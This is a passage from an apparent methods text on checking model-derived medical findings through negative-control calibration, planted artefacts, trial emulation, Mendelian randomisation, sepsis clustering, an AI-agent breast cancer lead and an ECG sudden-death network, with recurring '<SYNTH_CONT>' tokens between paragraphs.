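Suppose a sign in a scan predicts a disease with an odds ratio of 1.42. Its logarithm is 0.35 and its standard error is 0.07, so z = 0.35/0.07 = 5 and the ordinary p-value is about 0.0000006. The team then tests the sign against eight outcomes that it couldn't plausibly affect, each with the same standard error:

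| Controls | Odds ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1.49 | 0.4 |

Five of the eight are significant at 0.05, though none of the effects is real. The mean of the logarithms is μ = 0.2. Their average squared distance from it is 0.015, of which 0.07² = 0.005 is due to chance. The remaining 0.010 is τ², so τ = 0.1. The corrected statistic is

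z = (0.35 − 0.2) / √(0.010 + 0.005) = 1.22

and the p-value is 0.22. The sign predicts the disease only slightly better than it predicts things it can't affect. To reach a p-value of 0.05 it would need an odds ratio of about 1.55. More patients would reduce s but not the bias, so even with an unlimited number and the same odds ratio, the p-value would be 0.14. Eight controls are few for estimating a spread, and a real study should have several dozen. *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones* used 38, including vitamin C and an allergy tablet.

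The same formula explains the result for sertraline. The harmless drugs had an average log odds ratio of 0.90, or an odds ratio of about 2.5. Sertraline's odds ratio was 2.2.

Schuemie and colleagues also estimated how many published results might remain statistically significant after such a correction. They collected effect estimates from the abstracts of 4,970 observational studies, and 82% of the estimates were significant. If the methods had no bias on average but a spread of τ = 0.25, only 38% would remain significant. With an average bias and a spread of 0.5 each (μ = τ = 0.5), which they consider large but realistic, 14% would. These figures depend on assumed biases, since nobody ran controls for each study. The correction will also make many real effects non-significant.

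### Controls that share the bias

Calibration works only if the controls are subject to the same kinds of bias as the real question. Schuemie and colleagues give the example of diet research, where other foods would make good controls but the last digit of a person's postcode would not. The digit is unrelated to income, habits or health, so testing it would reveal no bias and make any method look sound.

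For ascites and liver cancer, ingrown nails would be almost as useless a control, because cirrhosis doesn't cause them. Easy bruising is a better control, because a scarred liver makes too little of the proteins that help blood to clot. Fluid in the abdomen doesn't cause bruises, so if ascites predicted bruising strongly, the team would have reason to suspect that cirrhosis also explained the link with cancer. To choose this control, someone has to think of liver disease, but the team need not have recorded it. Researchers made a similar choice when they tested the electrocardiogram sign on deaths that did not come from a disturbed heart rhythm.

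Controls can also have too much bias. Six of the harmless drugs in the bleeding study treat ulcers or the anaemia that can follow bleeding, so people who bleed are more likely to take them. Without these six, the average odds ratio falls from about 2.5 to 2.1. Schuemie and colleagues would keep such drugs, because nobody knows all the biases that affect the drug under study. Keeping them is reasonable for a cautious estimate, but the corrected p-value depends partly on the choice of controls, so a team should fix its list before looking at the results.

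A clear association with a negative control is evidence of bias, but finding none is only weak evidence against it. *Undersmoothed LASSO Models for Propensity Score Weighting and Synthetic Negative Control Exposures* (2025) notes that using negative controls to detect unmeasured confounding requires extra assumptions about how the confounder relates to both the control and the real exposure. The data can't confirm those assumptions.

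### Planting a pattern

Negative controls measure false findings, but they don't show whether a method can keep a real pattern while discarding an artefact. To test that, researchers can add a real effect and an artefact to real data. To plant the effect, they can choose a feature that has no influence on an outcome and add invented cases among the patients who have it until their risk doubles. This leaves any existing bias in place. To plant the artefact, they can paste a hospital's tag onto 80% of the scans of patients who later fell ill and 20% of the others.

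Both patterns predict the outcome, so a search for associations should report both, and the useful measure is how many of each remain after the later checks. Suppose a team plants 20 real effects and 20 artefacts, and 14 real effects (70%) and 3 artefacts (15%) remain after adjustment and a test in a hospital without the tags. Passing these checks then multiplies the odds that a candidate is real rather than an artefact by 4.7. In the earlier example, there were four confounded candidates for every real one, and repeated ordinary replication did not change that ratio. If these checks worked as well on those candidates as on the planted ones, 54% of the surviving candidates would be real instead of 20%. But the 15% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 20 artefacts, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%.

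When researchers have planted artefacts, it has mostly been to test tools for inspecting models. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In one set-up they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. Other artefacts were stripes and a blurred background. To check that a network relied on an artefact, they added it to images of other classes. They counted the network as relying on the artefact if its answer changed to the class in which the artefact had been planted more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

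They then compared the explanations that several tools gave for both kinds of network. Saliency maps and similar tools could reveal a visible artefact such as the tag when the researchers knew what to look for, but they did less well with the blur. The maps also sometimes highlighted an artefact in a network that did not rely on it. When the tested images did not contain the artefact, as happens when nobody suspects one, no tool reliably distinguished the two kinds of network.

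The team also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, after telling only some of them about possible artefacts. Without the warning, none of the tools helped people notice the problem. With the warning, only one tool helped, and only for visible artefacts. It measures how much a network depends on a concept the user has named. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, reports that explanations do contain a significant amount of information about unknown artefacts. Both results can be true, because a saliency map can contain information that people don't notice.

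Researchers can plant an artefact without altering an image, by choosing which images to train on. Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, used microscope slides of tumours from many medical centres. They trained a network without any slides from one centre, then trained it again with that centre's slides of every cancer except one. Suppose the first network misclassifies 10% of the centre's lung cancers and 10% of its breast cancers. The second, trained on the centre's breast cancers but not its lung cancers, misclassifies 40% of the lung cancers and 5% of the breast cancers. The added slides made the lung results worse, probably because the network had linked the centre's staining or scanner with breast cancer. The score is the change in the lung error rate minus the change in the breast error rate, 0.30 − (−0.05) = 0.35, where 0 would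 mean no such reliance. On the real slides, they found that networks depended substantially on the centre.

Planted patterns are usually easier to detect than natural ones. A tag has sharp edges and sits in a corner, whereas a scanner leaves traces across the whole image. *Ensuring medical AI safety* therefore combines planted artefacts with ones that were already in the data, such as the coloured plasters that often appear beside harmless moles. It also includes electrocardiograms, where artefacts are harder to spot by eye. A team testing a candidate finding should plant faint artefacts as well as obvious ones, and have a colleague choose them in secret so that the team doesn't know where to look.

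## Evidence about causes: natural experiments, genetics, laboratory work and trials

Planted patterns show how often a method mistakes an artefact for a sign of disease, but they can't show whether a particular candidate finding comes from the disease, or whether acting on it would help anyone. To learn that, researchers need a comparison in which something unrelated to the patients' health determined who had the sign or got the treatment. In a randomised trial this is a computer's random numbers, and in a natural experiment it is a chance event.

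### Accidents that work like trials

Grote and Buchholz, in *Machine Learning in Public Health and the Prediction-Intervention Gap*, discuss a 2022 study by Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who trained a model to predict heart attacks and compared its predictions with doctors' decisions about whom to test. Doctors tested many patients with a low predicted risk and failed to test many with a high one. A doctor who skipped the test might have noticed something that wasn't in the records, so the mismatch alone doesn't prove a mistake. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore compared emergency shifts, because doctors on some shifts test more patients than doctors on others, and patients don't choose their shift. The comparison confirmed that doctors were testing the wrong patients.

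A change in hospital policy can show whether a pattern comes from how patients are cared for. A hospital might switch from letting doctors decide who gets a lactate test to testing everyone on arrival. If a sepsis model immediately becomes less accurate, the lost accuracy probably came from the doctors' suspicion, which had determined who was tested.

Comparing patients just above and just below a model's alert threshold can show whether acting on its predictions helps. If a hospital sends an alert for scores of 60 or higher, patients who score 59 and 60 are almost equally ill, but only those who score 60 get the alert. A sudden drop in the death rate at 60 would suggest that the alert saved lives.

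### Imitating a trial with insurance records

Where no natural experiment exists, researchers can design a study of existing records as though it were a trial, a method called target trial emulation. They specify the patients, treatment, alternative, outcome and length of follow-up, then look for people in the records who fit each group. But doctors chose the treatments, so the groups may differ in ways that affect the outcome.

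RCT-DUPLICATE, a project at Harvard, measured how much this matters by emulating 32 drug trials in three US insurance databases. Wang and Schneeweiss describe the method in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*. The team used more than 100 facts about each patient to estimate the probability that the patient would get the trial drug rather than the alternative. They then paired patients who had nearly the same probability but had received different drugs. They registered every protocol before looking at the outcomes.

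Three of the trials show what the pairing can and can't do. A ratio below 1 means fewer events on the drug:

| Trial | Ratio in the trial | Ratio in the records, before pairing | Ratio in the records, after pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| HORIZON-PFT (osteoporosis) | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| IMPACT (chronic lung disease) | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

In LEADER, the raw records made the drug look more than three times as effective as it was, and pairing removed most of the error. Pairing removed only some of the error in IMPACT, where the trial found a clear benefit (95% interval 0.80 to 0.90) but the records suggested harm (1.04 to 1.23).

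The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82 across all the trials, 0.93 for the 16 that the records could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. The records led to the same conclusion about statistical significance in 94% of the close emulations and 56% of the others. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the team chose trials whose main confounders appear in insurance records and sorted the emulations into close and less close after seeing the results. A wide range of results would also agree with an imprecise trial. In one of the two trials that the team emulated before the results were public, the ratio was 1.28 in the trial and 1.35 in the records, but the trial's interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79.

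Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 such pairs, including those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 closer emulations. The ratios from records averaged 3% lower than those from trials, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The ratios were 9% lower for major cardiovascular events and 20% higher for respiratory outcomes. Agreement seems to be harder to reach in cancer, since *Target trial emulation in oncology* reports that only 9 of 21 emulations met both of its criteria.

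Trials and studies of patient records can disagree for reasons other than confounding. Heyard and colleagues, whose work the 2026 review describes, reanalysed 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs. Much of the disagreement was associated with three features of the trials, which were starting treatment in hospital, requiring patients to stop an existing drug when they joined, and testing drugs that act slowly. In those cases, the analysis of records may have been a reasonable answer to a slightly different question.

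A candidate finding poses a further problem for emulation, which needs a decision made on a particular day, such as starting a drug. Nobody decides to have I87, the unexplained liver pattern that Glyph found, so Glyph's adjustment for confounders had no such decision to build on. Researchers could still use emulation to test whether a treatment works better in patients with I87 than in others. The result would help show whether doctors can act on the pattern, but not what causes it.

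### Genes that raise a marker

Which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child inherits is a matter of chance, and Mendelian randomisation uses this as a natural experiment. If a marker causes a disease, people who inherit a variant that raises the marker should get the disease more often. The estimate is a ratio:

effect of the marker on the disease = effect of the variant on the disease ÷ effect of the variant on the marker

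It is valid under three assumptions:

1. The variant changes the marker.
2. No confounder links the variant with the disease. Ancestry can do so, because some variants and some diseases are both more common in certain populations.
3. The variant affects the disease only through the marker.

Researchers can check the first assumption directly, but they can only look for signs that the other two are false.

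The best-known surprise from this method concerns HDL cholesterol, the cholesterol carried in the blood by high-density lipoproteins. These particles can take cholesterol from the tissues back to the liver, which seemed to explain why people with high HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. In a 2012 study by Voight and colleagues, each standard deviation of higher HDL cholesterol was associated with 38% lower odds of a heart attack (odds ratio 0.62).

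Voight and colleagues also studied a variant of the gene LIPG that raises HDL cholesterol by 0.14 millimoles per litre and hardly changes other blood fats. If HDL cholesterol were as protective as the ordinary association suggested, carriers would have had an odds ratio for heart attack of about 0.87. Their odds ratio was 0.99, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.11. Using logarithms in the formula above, the effect per millimole per litre is ln(0.99)/0.14 = −0.07, compared with an expected ln(0.87)/0.14 = −0.99. Genes that raise LDL cholesterol did raise the risk of a heart attack, so the method could detect a cause in the same kind of data.

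Trials of drugs that raise HDL cholesterol supported the genetic results. Torcetrapib raised it by about 72%, but the manufacturer stopped the main trial in 2006 because more patients were dying on the drug than on placebo. Dalcetrapib raised it by about a third and had no effect on cardiovascular events. Anacetrapib doubled it and reduced major coronary events by 9%, roughly the reduction expected from its lowering of non-HDL cholesterol. The torcetrapib result is weak evidence on its own because the drug also raised blood pressure. Together with the genetic results, the trials make it unlikely that raising HDL cholesterol by such means prevents heart attacks. Doctors still use HDL cholesterol to estimate risk, and they can use C-reactive protein in the same way.

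Mendelian randomisation can also give badly wrong results. In the invented patients used earlier, cirrhosis causes both ascites and liver cancer, and ascites has no effect on the cancer. Suppose a gene variant raises the share of people with cirrhosis from 10% to 12%. The share with ascites then rises from 6.8% to 7.76%, and the share who develop liver cancer rises from 1.45% to 1.64%. The formula gives 0.19/0.96, so ascites appears to add 20 percentage points to the risk of cancer. The error arises because the variant affects cancer through cirrhosis, which breaks the assumption that it acts only through the marker, ascites.

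To study a pattern taken from a model, researchers could measure it in people who have had both a scan and a genetic test, then look for variants that are associated with it. But to judge whether a variant acts only through the pattern, they need to know what the pattern is.

### What a trial of a marker tests

A randomised trial provides the strongest evidence that people can act on a finding, but trials of the same marker can answer quite different questions:

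| Who is randomised, and to what | What a benefit shows |
|---|---|
| Patients with the marker, to a drug or placebo | The drug helps these patients |
| All patients, to a drug or placebo, with results split by marker | The drug helps, and perhaps helps one group more |
| All patients, to doctors who see the marker or doctors who don't | Knowing the marker improves care |
| Patients with the marker, to a drug that changes it or placebo | The marker may be a cause, if the drug does nothing else |

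A model that identifies high-risk patients is easily mistaken for one that identifies patients who respond to a drug. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model flags the 10% of patients at highest risk, and that 20% of them die within a year, compared with 8% of the others. A drug reduces deaths by a quarter in both groups, to 15% and 6%. A trial in flagged patients would succeed, and its sponsors might announce that the model identifies people who respond to the drug, even though the drug reduces risk by the same proportion in everyone else. The flag is still useful because treating 100 flagged patients prevents 5 deaths, while treating 100 of the others prevents 2.

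The questions also require trials of different sizes. A trial of the drug in flagged patients would need about 900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting its effect. A trial of the flag would randomise doctors to see it or not, and only flagged patients whose doctors see it would get the drug. Showing the flag would reduce deaths among all patients only from 9.2% to 8.7%, and a trial would need about 51,000 patients in each group to detect that. This probably helps explain why researchers more often test a treatment in flagged patients than the use of the flag itself.

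The second design compares the treatment's effect in people with and without the marker. It can test whether people with the electrocardiogram sign of sudden death gain more than others from an implanted defibrillator.

### Four kinds of sepsis

Dozens of drugs have failed in sepsis, perhaps because the diagnosis covers several illnesses that need different treatments. *Derivation, Validation, and Potential Treatment Implications of Novel Clinical Phenotypes for Sepsis* (Seymour, Kennedy and colleagues, 2019) used a clustering program to try to find those illnesses. The program starts with a chosen number of groups, puts each patient in the group whose average patient is most similar, recalculates the averages, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. Unlike a prediction model, it has no outcome to predict. The researchers gave it 29 facts about each of 20,189 patients at 12 hospitals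 in Pennsylvania, such as age, temperature and blood test results, and chose four groups, which they called α, β, γ and δ.

The four groups differed in their blood markers of immune response and in how many patients died. To explore what this meant for treatment, Seymour and colleagues reused data from three sepsis trials. They drew patients at random from each trial to simulate new trials in sets of 10,000, changing only the mix of the four groups. One of the real trials had found no benefit from early goal-directed therapy, a protocol for giving fluids and other treatment to reach fixed targets. In simulated versions of that trial, the chance of finding benefit was more than 33% with some mixes, and the chance of finding harm was more than 60% with others.

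The simulated trials resampled the same patients, so a chance excess of deaths among δ patients in the original trial would recur in the simulations. Seymour and colleagues called their findings exploratory, and the way to test this finding would have been a randomised trial in δ patients.

A later trial provides a partial check on another of the simulations. The original trial of activated protein C found that the drug saved lives. According to the review *Aiming for precision*, adding α patients, who are the least ill, made this benefit disappear in the simulations. The later trial, in patients with septic shock, found no benefit, although the simulations might lead one to expect the drug to work in very ill patients. The manufacturer withdrew it in 2011. The first result may have been due to chance, or ordinary care may have improved between the trials. Either would explain the drug's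 failure better than the mix of patient groups.

The groups themselves have also held up poorly. Yoon, Sjöholm and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Validation of Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes*, repeated the clustering on 48,246 hospital stays in Stockholm, Oxford and Oslo. They compared the groups that each city's own data produced with those that the Pennsylvania definitions assigned to the same patients. They measured agreement by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The table shows deaths in hospital within 28 days, with patients grouped by the Pennsylvania definitions:

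| Group | Typical patient in Pennsylvania | Pennsylvania | Stockholm | Oxford | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | Little organ damage | 2% | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| β | Older, with kidney trouble | 5% | 13% | 14% | 19% |
| γ | Inflamed, with lung trouble | 15% | 19% | 12% | 18% |
| δ | In shock, with liver trouble | 32% | 33% | 21% | 44% |
| Kappa | | | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The α patients died least often and the δ patients most often everywhere, so the definitions do predict death in new hospitals. But the order of β and γ reversed in Oxford, and their death rates were about equal in Oslo. The low kappas also mean that a patient's group depended heavily on which hospital's data had defined it. We would expect this if sepsis varied smoothly in severity and the program divided it into four groups because it was set to produce four.

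Some of the structure in the original data may also come from doctors' decisions about which tests to order. In Pennsylvania, 21 of the 29 variables were missing for more than a fifth of patients, and 12 of those were missing for more than half. Seymour and colleagues filled the gaps with estimates.

Two smaller studies are consistent with this. *Treatment effect of intravenous high-dose selenium in sepsis phenotypes* sorted the patients of an old trial into the four groups and found no difference in long-term deaths between them. In the α group, 20.8% of patients died, a much higher share than in the original work. *Identification and Characterization of Sepsis Phenotypes in an Indian Cohort* also found four groups, but deaths were highest in the one matched with β (34%) and lower in the one matched with δ (27%).

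Other researchers used immunology to choose their groups. *Precision Immunotherapy to Improve Sepsis Outcomes* (Giamarellos-Bourboulis, Kotsaki and Kotsamidi, 2025) reports the ImmunoSep trial, which used blood markers to find patients whose immune systems were either overactive or exhausted. According to the review *Sepsis*, patients with overactive immune systems got anakinra, which dampens inflammation, and those with exhausted ones got interferon-gamma, which stimulates immune cells. The control group got placebo. Infection Control Today's *Precision Immunotherapy Shows Promise for Improving Organ Dysfunction in Sepsis* (2026) reports that organ function in the 276 patients improved more by day 9 with the drugs than with placebo. The difference in deaths was not significant.

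That is better evidence than the clusters have, because the trial assigned the drugs at random. The value of the markers is still uncertain. The trial can't show whether a mismatched drug would have worked as well, because everyone on active treatment got the drug that matched their marker. *Dynamic trajectories of sepsis-induced immunoparalysis* adds that the cut-off for an exhausted immune system needs replication in broader groups of patients.

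### A lead in lobular breast cancer

On 27 August 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle announced a finding from AutoDiscovery, a system of AI agents that proposes hypotheses and tests them on a dataset. Ai2 reported that invasive lobular carcinoma, which makes up about 15% of US breast cancers, has a stronger immune signature than doctors had recognised, so an entire class of patients might benefit from immunotherapy. It described the finding as validated in a second dataset and in the laboratory.

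In *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*, the paper behind the announcement, Majumder, Linak and colleagues gave AutoDiscovery data on 1,097 patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection. The system tested 100 hypotheses, none of which was clinically useful. A breast cancer specialist spent about four hours writing short comments on 26 of them. Guided by these comments, the system then tested 500 more.

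AutoDiscovery ranked the results by surprise. Before and after each analysis, a language model estimated several times how likely the hypothesis was to be true, and the surprise was the change in its average estimate. Thirteen hypotheses became much more credible. The third on the list was that two genes, PDCD1 and CD274, are more active in lobular tumours than in ductal tumours, the most common kind. These genes make PD-1 and PD-L1, proteins that tumours can use to switch off immune cells and that some immunotherapy drugs block.

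A language model can fail to predict a result that is already known in medicine. Majumder and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work on the same Atlas had suggested a stronger immune response in lobular cancer. They add to that work by reporting the response across subtypes and looking for it in other data.

The second dataset, METABRIC, supports the association, but the difference is tiny. The researchers compared 74 lobular with 696 ductal cancers of the most common subtype. Median activity was 5.54 against 5.48 for PDCD1 (p = 0.034) and 5.51 against 5.45 for CD274 (p = 0.032). On the logarithmic scale used for such data, a gap of 0.06 means about 4% more activity. Neither difference would remain significant after correcting for testing two genes, though that correction is a little harsh because the activity of the two genes tends to be correlated.

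The laboratory work doesn't test for a difference between lobular and ductal cancer, because the team didn't stain any ductal tumours. It stained 12 lobular tumours and found more immune cells carrying PD-1 than in 6 samples of normal breast tissue, but ductal tumours may well contain more of these cells than normal tissue too. The staining does show that the cells are present in lobular tumours, and that the routine PD-L1 test may miss some of the immune activity. Five of the nine tumours that were negative on that test had many immune cells carrying PD-L1.

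The gene result could come from the way lobular cancer grows, without any difference in immunity. Lobular tumours tend to spread as single cells through normal tissue, so a sample usually contains a smaller share of tumour and more surrounding tissue, including immune cells. Genes active in immune cells would then look more active in the sample. Separate counts of immune cells inside and around lobular and ductal tumours, on the same slides, would help settle this.

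Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion. *Molecular evaluation of immunogenicity and genomic alterations in invasive lobular breast cancer*, on the website of the testing company Caris Life Sciences, reports lower PD-L1 in the immune cells of lobular tumours and describes the tumours' surroundings as immunologically cold. It also reports more mutations in lobular tumours, which might make some of these tumours respond to immunotherapy.

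Nobody in the study received immunotherapy, so its data can't show whether the drugs work. The paper cites two earlier trials. In one, 2 of 3 lobular cancers responded to a drug that blocks PD-1, against 1 of 13 ductal cancers. If tumour type made no difference, at least two of the three responses would fall among the lobular patients about 7% of the time. In the other, 26% of patients with lobular cancer benefited from a PD-L1 blocker with chemotherapy, but that trial had no ductal patients for comparison. GeekWire reports that the researchers cautioned that their findings don't prove immunotherapy would work in these patients.

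Several large trials of immunotherapy for early breast cancer excluded lobular tumours, and the finding is a fair argument against excluding them again. Researchers could start more cheaply with an ongoing trial that Majumder and colleagues mention, SWOG S2206, which admits patients with lobular or ductal tumours but doesn't balance them between its groups. They could still compare the drug's effect in the two types when the results are out, although with few lobular patients the answer may be imprecise.

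### Treatments that nobody can explain

If such a trial succeeded and nobody knew why, doctors would still use the drug, as they have used many others. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex London used this history to argue that we shouldn't reject an accurate medical AI system merely because nobody can explain it. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) set out his comparison in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* Much medical knowledge, like a machine-learning model, consists of associations, has little theory behind it, and is hard to explain. Medicine manages anyway because it can reliably test whether a treatment works.

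The last step limits how much the argument supports a candidate finding. Doctors accepted aspirin without knowing its mechanism because researchers had compared people who took it with people who didn't. Randomisation makes that comparison fair even when nobody understands the drug. A pattern in hospital records has had no such test, and Ratti and Zuchowski note that people usually discover a model's shortcuts only once it starts to make mistakes. They suggest that AI developers should adopt medicine's process of testing, which is more demanding than adopting only its willingness to use treatments that nobody understands.

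If a trial finds that patients live longer when doctors see a model's risk score, that is a good reason to use the score. The trial doesn't show that any pattern inside the model causes the disease, just as a successful trial of aspirin didn't show how aspirin works. London's argument therefore supports using a model, but gives little support to claims about what the model has discovered.

Knowing a mechanism still helps researchers guess which patients a trial's result will extend to, which side effects to watch for, and which confounders to measure. But even a convincing mechanism cannot replace a trial. The account of HDL particles carrying cholesterol away from the arteries was detailed and plausible, yet drugs based on it disappointed in trials involving tens of thousands of patients.

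Grote and Buchholz defend acting on predictions in some cases where neither a trial nor a mechanism is available. In public health, trials are expensive, slow and sometimes unethical, and statistical methods for finding causes depend on assumptions, such as no unmeasured confounding, that real data rarely satisfy. Grote and Buchholz argue that a purely predictive model can guide action if it stays accurate when circumstances change and people can work out from it when and how to intervene. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from internet searches, did not stay accurate. In 2013, news coverage led healthy people to search for flu, and the estimates rose far above the true number of cases.

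Their example of a model that meets both conditions predicts circulatory failure in intensive care. The monitors stay the same from day to day, and doctors already know several ways to treat the patient when the alarm sounds. A doctor who got an alarm for I87 would not know what to do next.

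## One finding followed through the tests: an ECG sign of sudden cardiac death

If doctors were warned that a patient was at risk of sudden cardiac death, they could implant a defibrillator, a small device under the skin with a wire to the heart. Such deaths often begin with ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's main pumping chambers quiver instead of beating, and the person dies within minutes unless a shock restores the rhythm. The device detects the fibrillation and delivers the shock. About 300,000 people a year in the United States still die of sudden cardiac death. According to Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*, the main difficulty is working out who needs the device.

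Cardiologists decide who should get a defibrillator mostly by the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that the heart pumps out with each beat. They measure it by ultrasound and usually consider a defibrillator if the fraction is 35% or lower. But many people who die suddenly had a normal result or never had the ultrasound, and most of the defibrillators implanted because of a low result never fire.

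An electrocardiogram (ECG) is much cheaper. It records each heartbeat from different directions in twelve tracings, called leads. Lead aVL shows the heartbeat roughly from the left shoulder. The tall spike in each beat, the QRS complex, appears as the electrical signal spreads through the ventricles. Its upward peak is the R wave, and the dip that may follow is the S wave.

In June 2026, Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, and four colleagues, including Mullainathan, published a study in *Nature* of a neural network that predicts sudden cardiac death from an ECG. The journal released a *Peer Review File* with the referees' reports and the team's replies. The study has two candidates for testing, the network's risk score and a slurred wave in lead aVL that the researchers noticed when they examined the network. Good evidence for the score may not be good evidence for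 the wave.

### From the submitted figures to the lockbox

The team had 441,614 ECGs from one Swedish region, linked to death certificates. They split the patients at random, using 30% to train the network and 30% to test it, and held back the remaining 40%. The network learned to predict sudden cardiac death in the period after each ECG. The team combined it with networks trained to estimate the ejection fraction and to distinguish sudden cardiac deaths from other deaths.

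Every result in the submitted paper came from the 30% test set. In a letter to the editor, Obermeyer and colleagues then set out their plan for the lockbox. They would retrain the network in exactly the same way on the 60% of the data they had already used, freeze it, and repeat the main analyses on the untouched 40%. They wrote that they would understand if the editor changed course because of the results. The published figures, as Patient Care's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) reports them, come from the lockbox, so they differ from the submitted ones:

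| | Submitted | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the Swedish data used for training | 30% | 60% |
| ECGs in the Swedish test | 89,414 | 119,541 |
| Patients in the Swedish test | 29,108 | 35,885 |
| AUC for sudden cardiac death | 0.837 | 0.872 |
| Share flagged as high-risk | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Sudden cardiac deaths within a year, flagged group | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Sudden cardiac deaths within a year, low ejection fraction | 4.4% | 4.6% |

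The network did better in the lockbox, probably because it had twice as much training data, whereas an overfitted network would have done worse. The team had also been making its main claims in public for more than two years. Stanford APARC's *(Machine) Learning About Sudden Cardiac Death* (2024), an announcement of a talk by Obermeyer, already describes better prediction than current methods and lower mortality among high-risk patients with defibrillators. The researchers therefore had little room to adjust their claims to the lockbox results.

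The lockbox, like any held-out data, could not reveal a problem that affects the whole region. The analysis also counts ECGs rather than people, so its rates can overstate the share of flagged people who die suddenly. Suppose the network flags 100 people. Five of them die suddenly and have three flagged ECGs each, while the other 95 have two each. Then 15 of the 205 flagged ECGs, or 7.3%, come before a sudden death, although only 5% of the people die. Seriously ill people do tend to have more ECGs. The *Peer Review File* lists 112 patients who died suddenly, with 538 ECGs in total, an average of 4.8 each, compared with about three for everyone else.

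Repeated ECGs can also make a result look more precise than it is, as repeated scans probably did in the Glyph study. The test set had 465 ECGs that preceded a sudden death within a year. The submitted AUC of 0.837 has a 95% interval from 0.810 to 0.862, about what one would expect if those ECGs were 465 unrelated cases. With 112 unrelated cases, the interval would be about 0.79 to 0.88, and even its lower end is far better than guessing.

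### What the score adds to an ultrasound

Dockrill (2026), in *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death*, reports that the ejection fraction failed to identify 86.1% of the patients whom the network flagged. This makes the ultrasound sound worse than it is, because many of these patients had probably never had one. In the submitted data, the subgroup figures in the *Peer Review File* imply the following split of the flagged ECGs:

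| Ejection fraction on record | Flagged ECGs, approximately | Sudden cardiac deaths within a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 840 | 4.9% |
| Above 35% | 440 | 4.6% |
| 35% or lower | 290 | 11.6% |

More than half of the flagged ECGs came from patients with no ejection fraction on record. Patients with a fraction above 35% provide better evidence that the network adds information, because their ultrasound results had not indicated a defibrillator. In that group, 0.8% of all ECGs came before a sudden death, compared with 4.6% of flagged ECGs. In the published results, the rate among flagged patients with a normal ejection fraction was 6.4%, according to Patient Care.

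The network and a low ejection fraction largely identify different people. Of the ECGs that preceded a sudden death in the submitted data, the network flagged 20.4%, and 18.1% came from patients with a low ejection fraction. Allowing for overlap, using both would have identified about 31%, a real improvement on ejection fraction alone, but would still have missed more than two-thirds.

The network ranks patients less well within the groups from which cardiologists have to choose. Its AUC was 0.74 among patients with a low ejection fraction and 0.76 among those who had recently had a heart attack, compared with 0.84 among patients with no ejection fraction on record, who range from healthy to very ill.

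The second of the four claims, that a pattern adds to what is known, has good support for the score against the ejection fraction, but less against a full set of known risk factors. Age matters most among these factors, because an ECG may contain clues to a person's age, and older people are more likely to die suddenly. One of the team's replies to the referees compares the network with a model based on ejection fraction, age and sex, using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0). Both scored 0.011, but sudden death is so rare that giving every patient the average risk would have scored the same, so this comparison can't show which model is better.

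### The United States and Taiwan

The researchers also tested the network in two other countries without retraining it. Neither dataset included the outcome used in Sweden, so they tested it on related outcomes. In a large US health system, they tested whether it could predict ventricular fibrillation or ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm that can turn into fibrillation. In Taiwan, they tested whether it could distinguish patients who later had a cardiac arrest caused by a disturbed rhythm from control patients at a hospital. Patient Care gives the published AUCs as 0.822 in the United States and 0.767 in Taiwan. Of the 2.2% of US ECGs that the network rated riskiest, 29.1% were followed by one of the two arrhythmias within a year, compared with 3.8% of all the US ECGs.

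One referee called some of this validation "forced" and suggested moving it to the supplement or deleting it, because the patients and outcomes were so different from those in Sweden. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledged the differences but kept the results in the main text. They argued that every measure of sudden cardiac death has faults, so it is useful to test the network against several. For example, death certificates can give the wrong cause, and doctors can record an arrhythmia only if the patient is on a monitor.

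This is a good reply, because a network that had only fitted the habits of the doctors who fill in Swedish death certificates would not predict arrhythmias in US hospitals. But the two tests used different outcomes, so we can't tell whether the network lost accuracy abroad, as most models do.

The same referee asked why the network predicted ventricular arrhythmias better in the United States than in Sweden (AUCs of 0.792 and 0.743 in the submitted manuscript). The team's main explanation is that US patients vary more, which makes them easier to rank. The average predicted risk was 2.9% in the United States (standard deviation 4.1 points) and 0.5% in Sweden (standard deviation 0.9 points).

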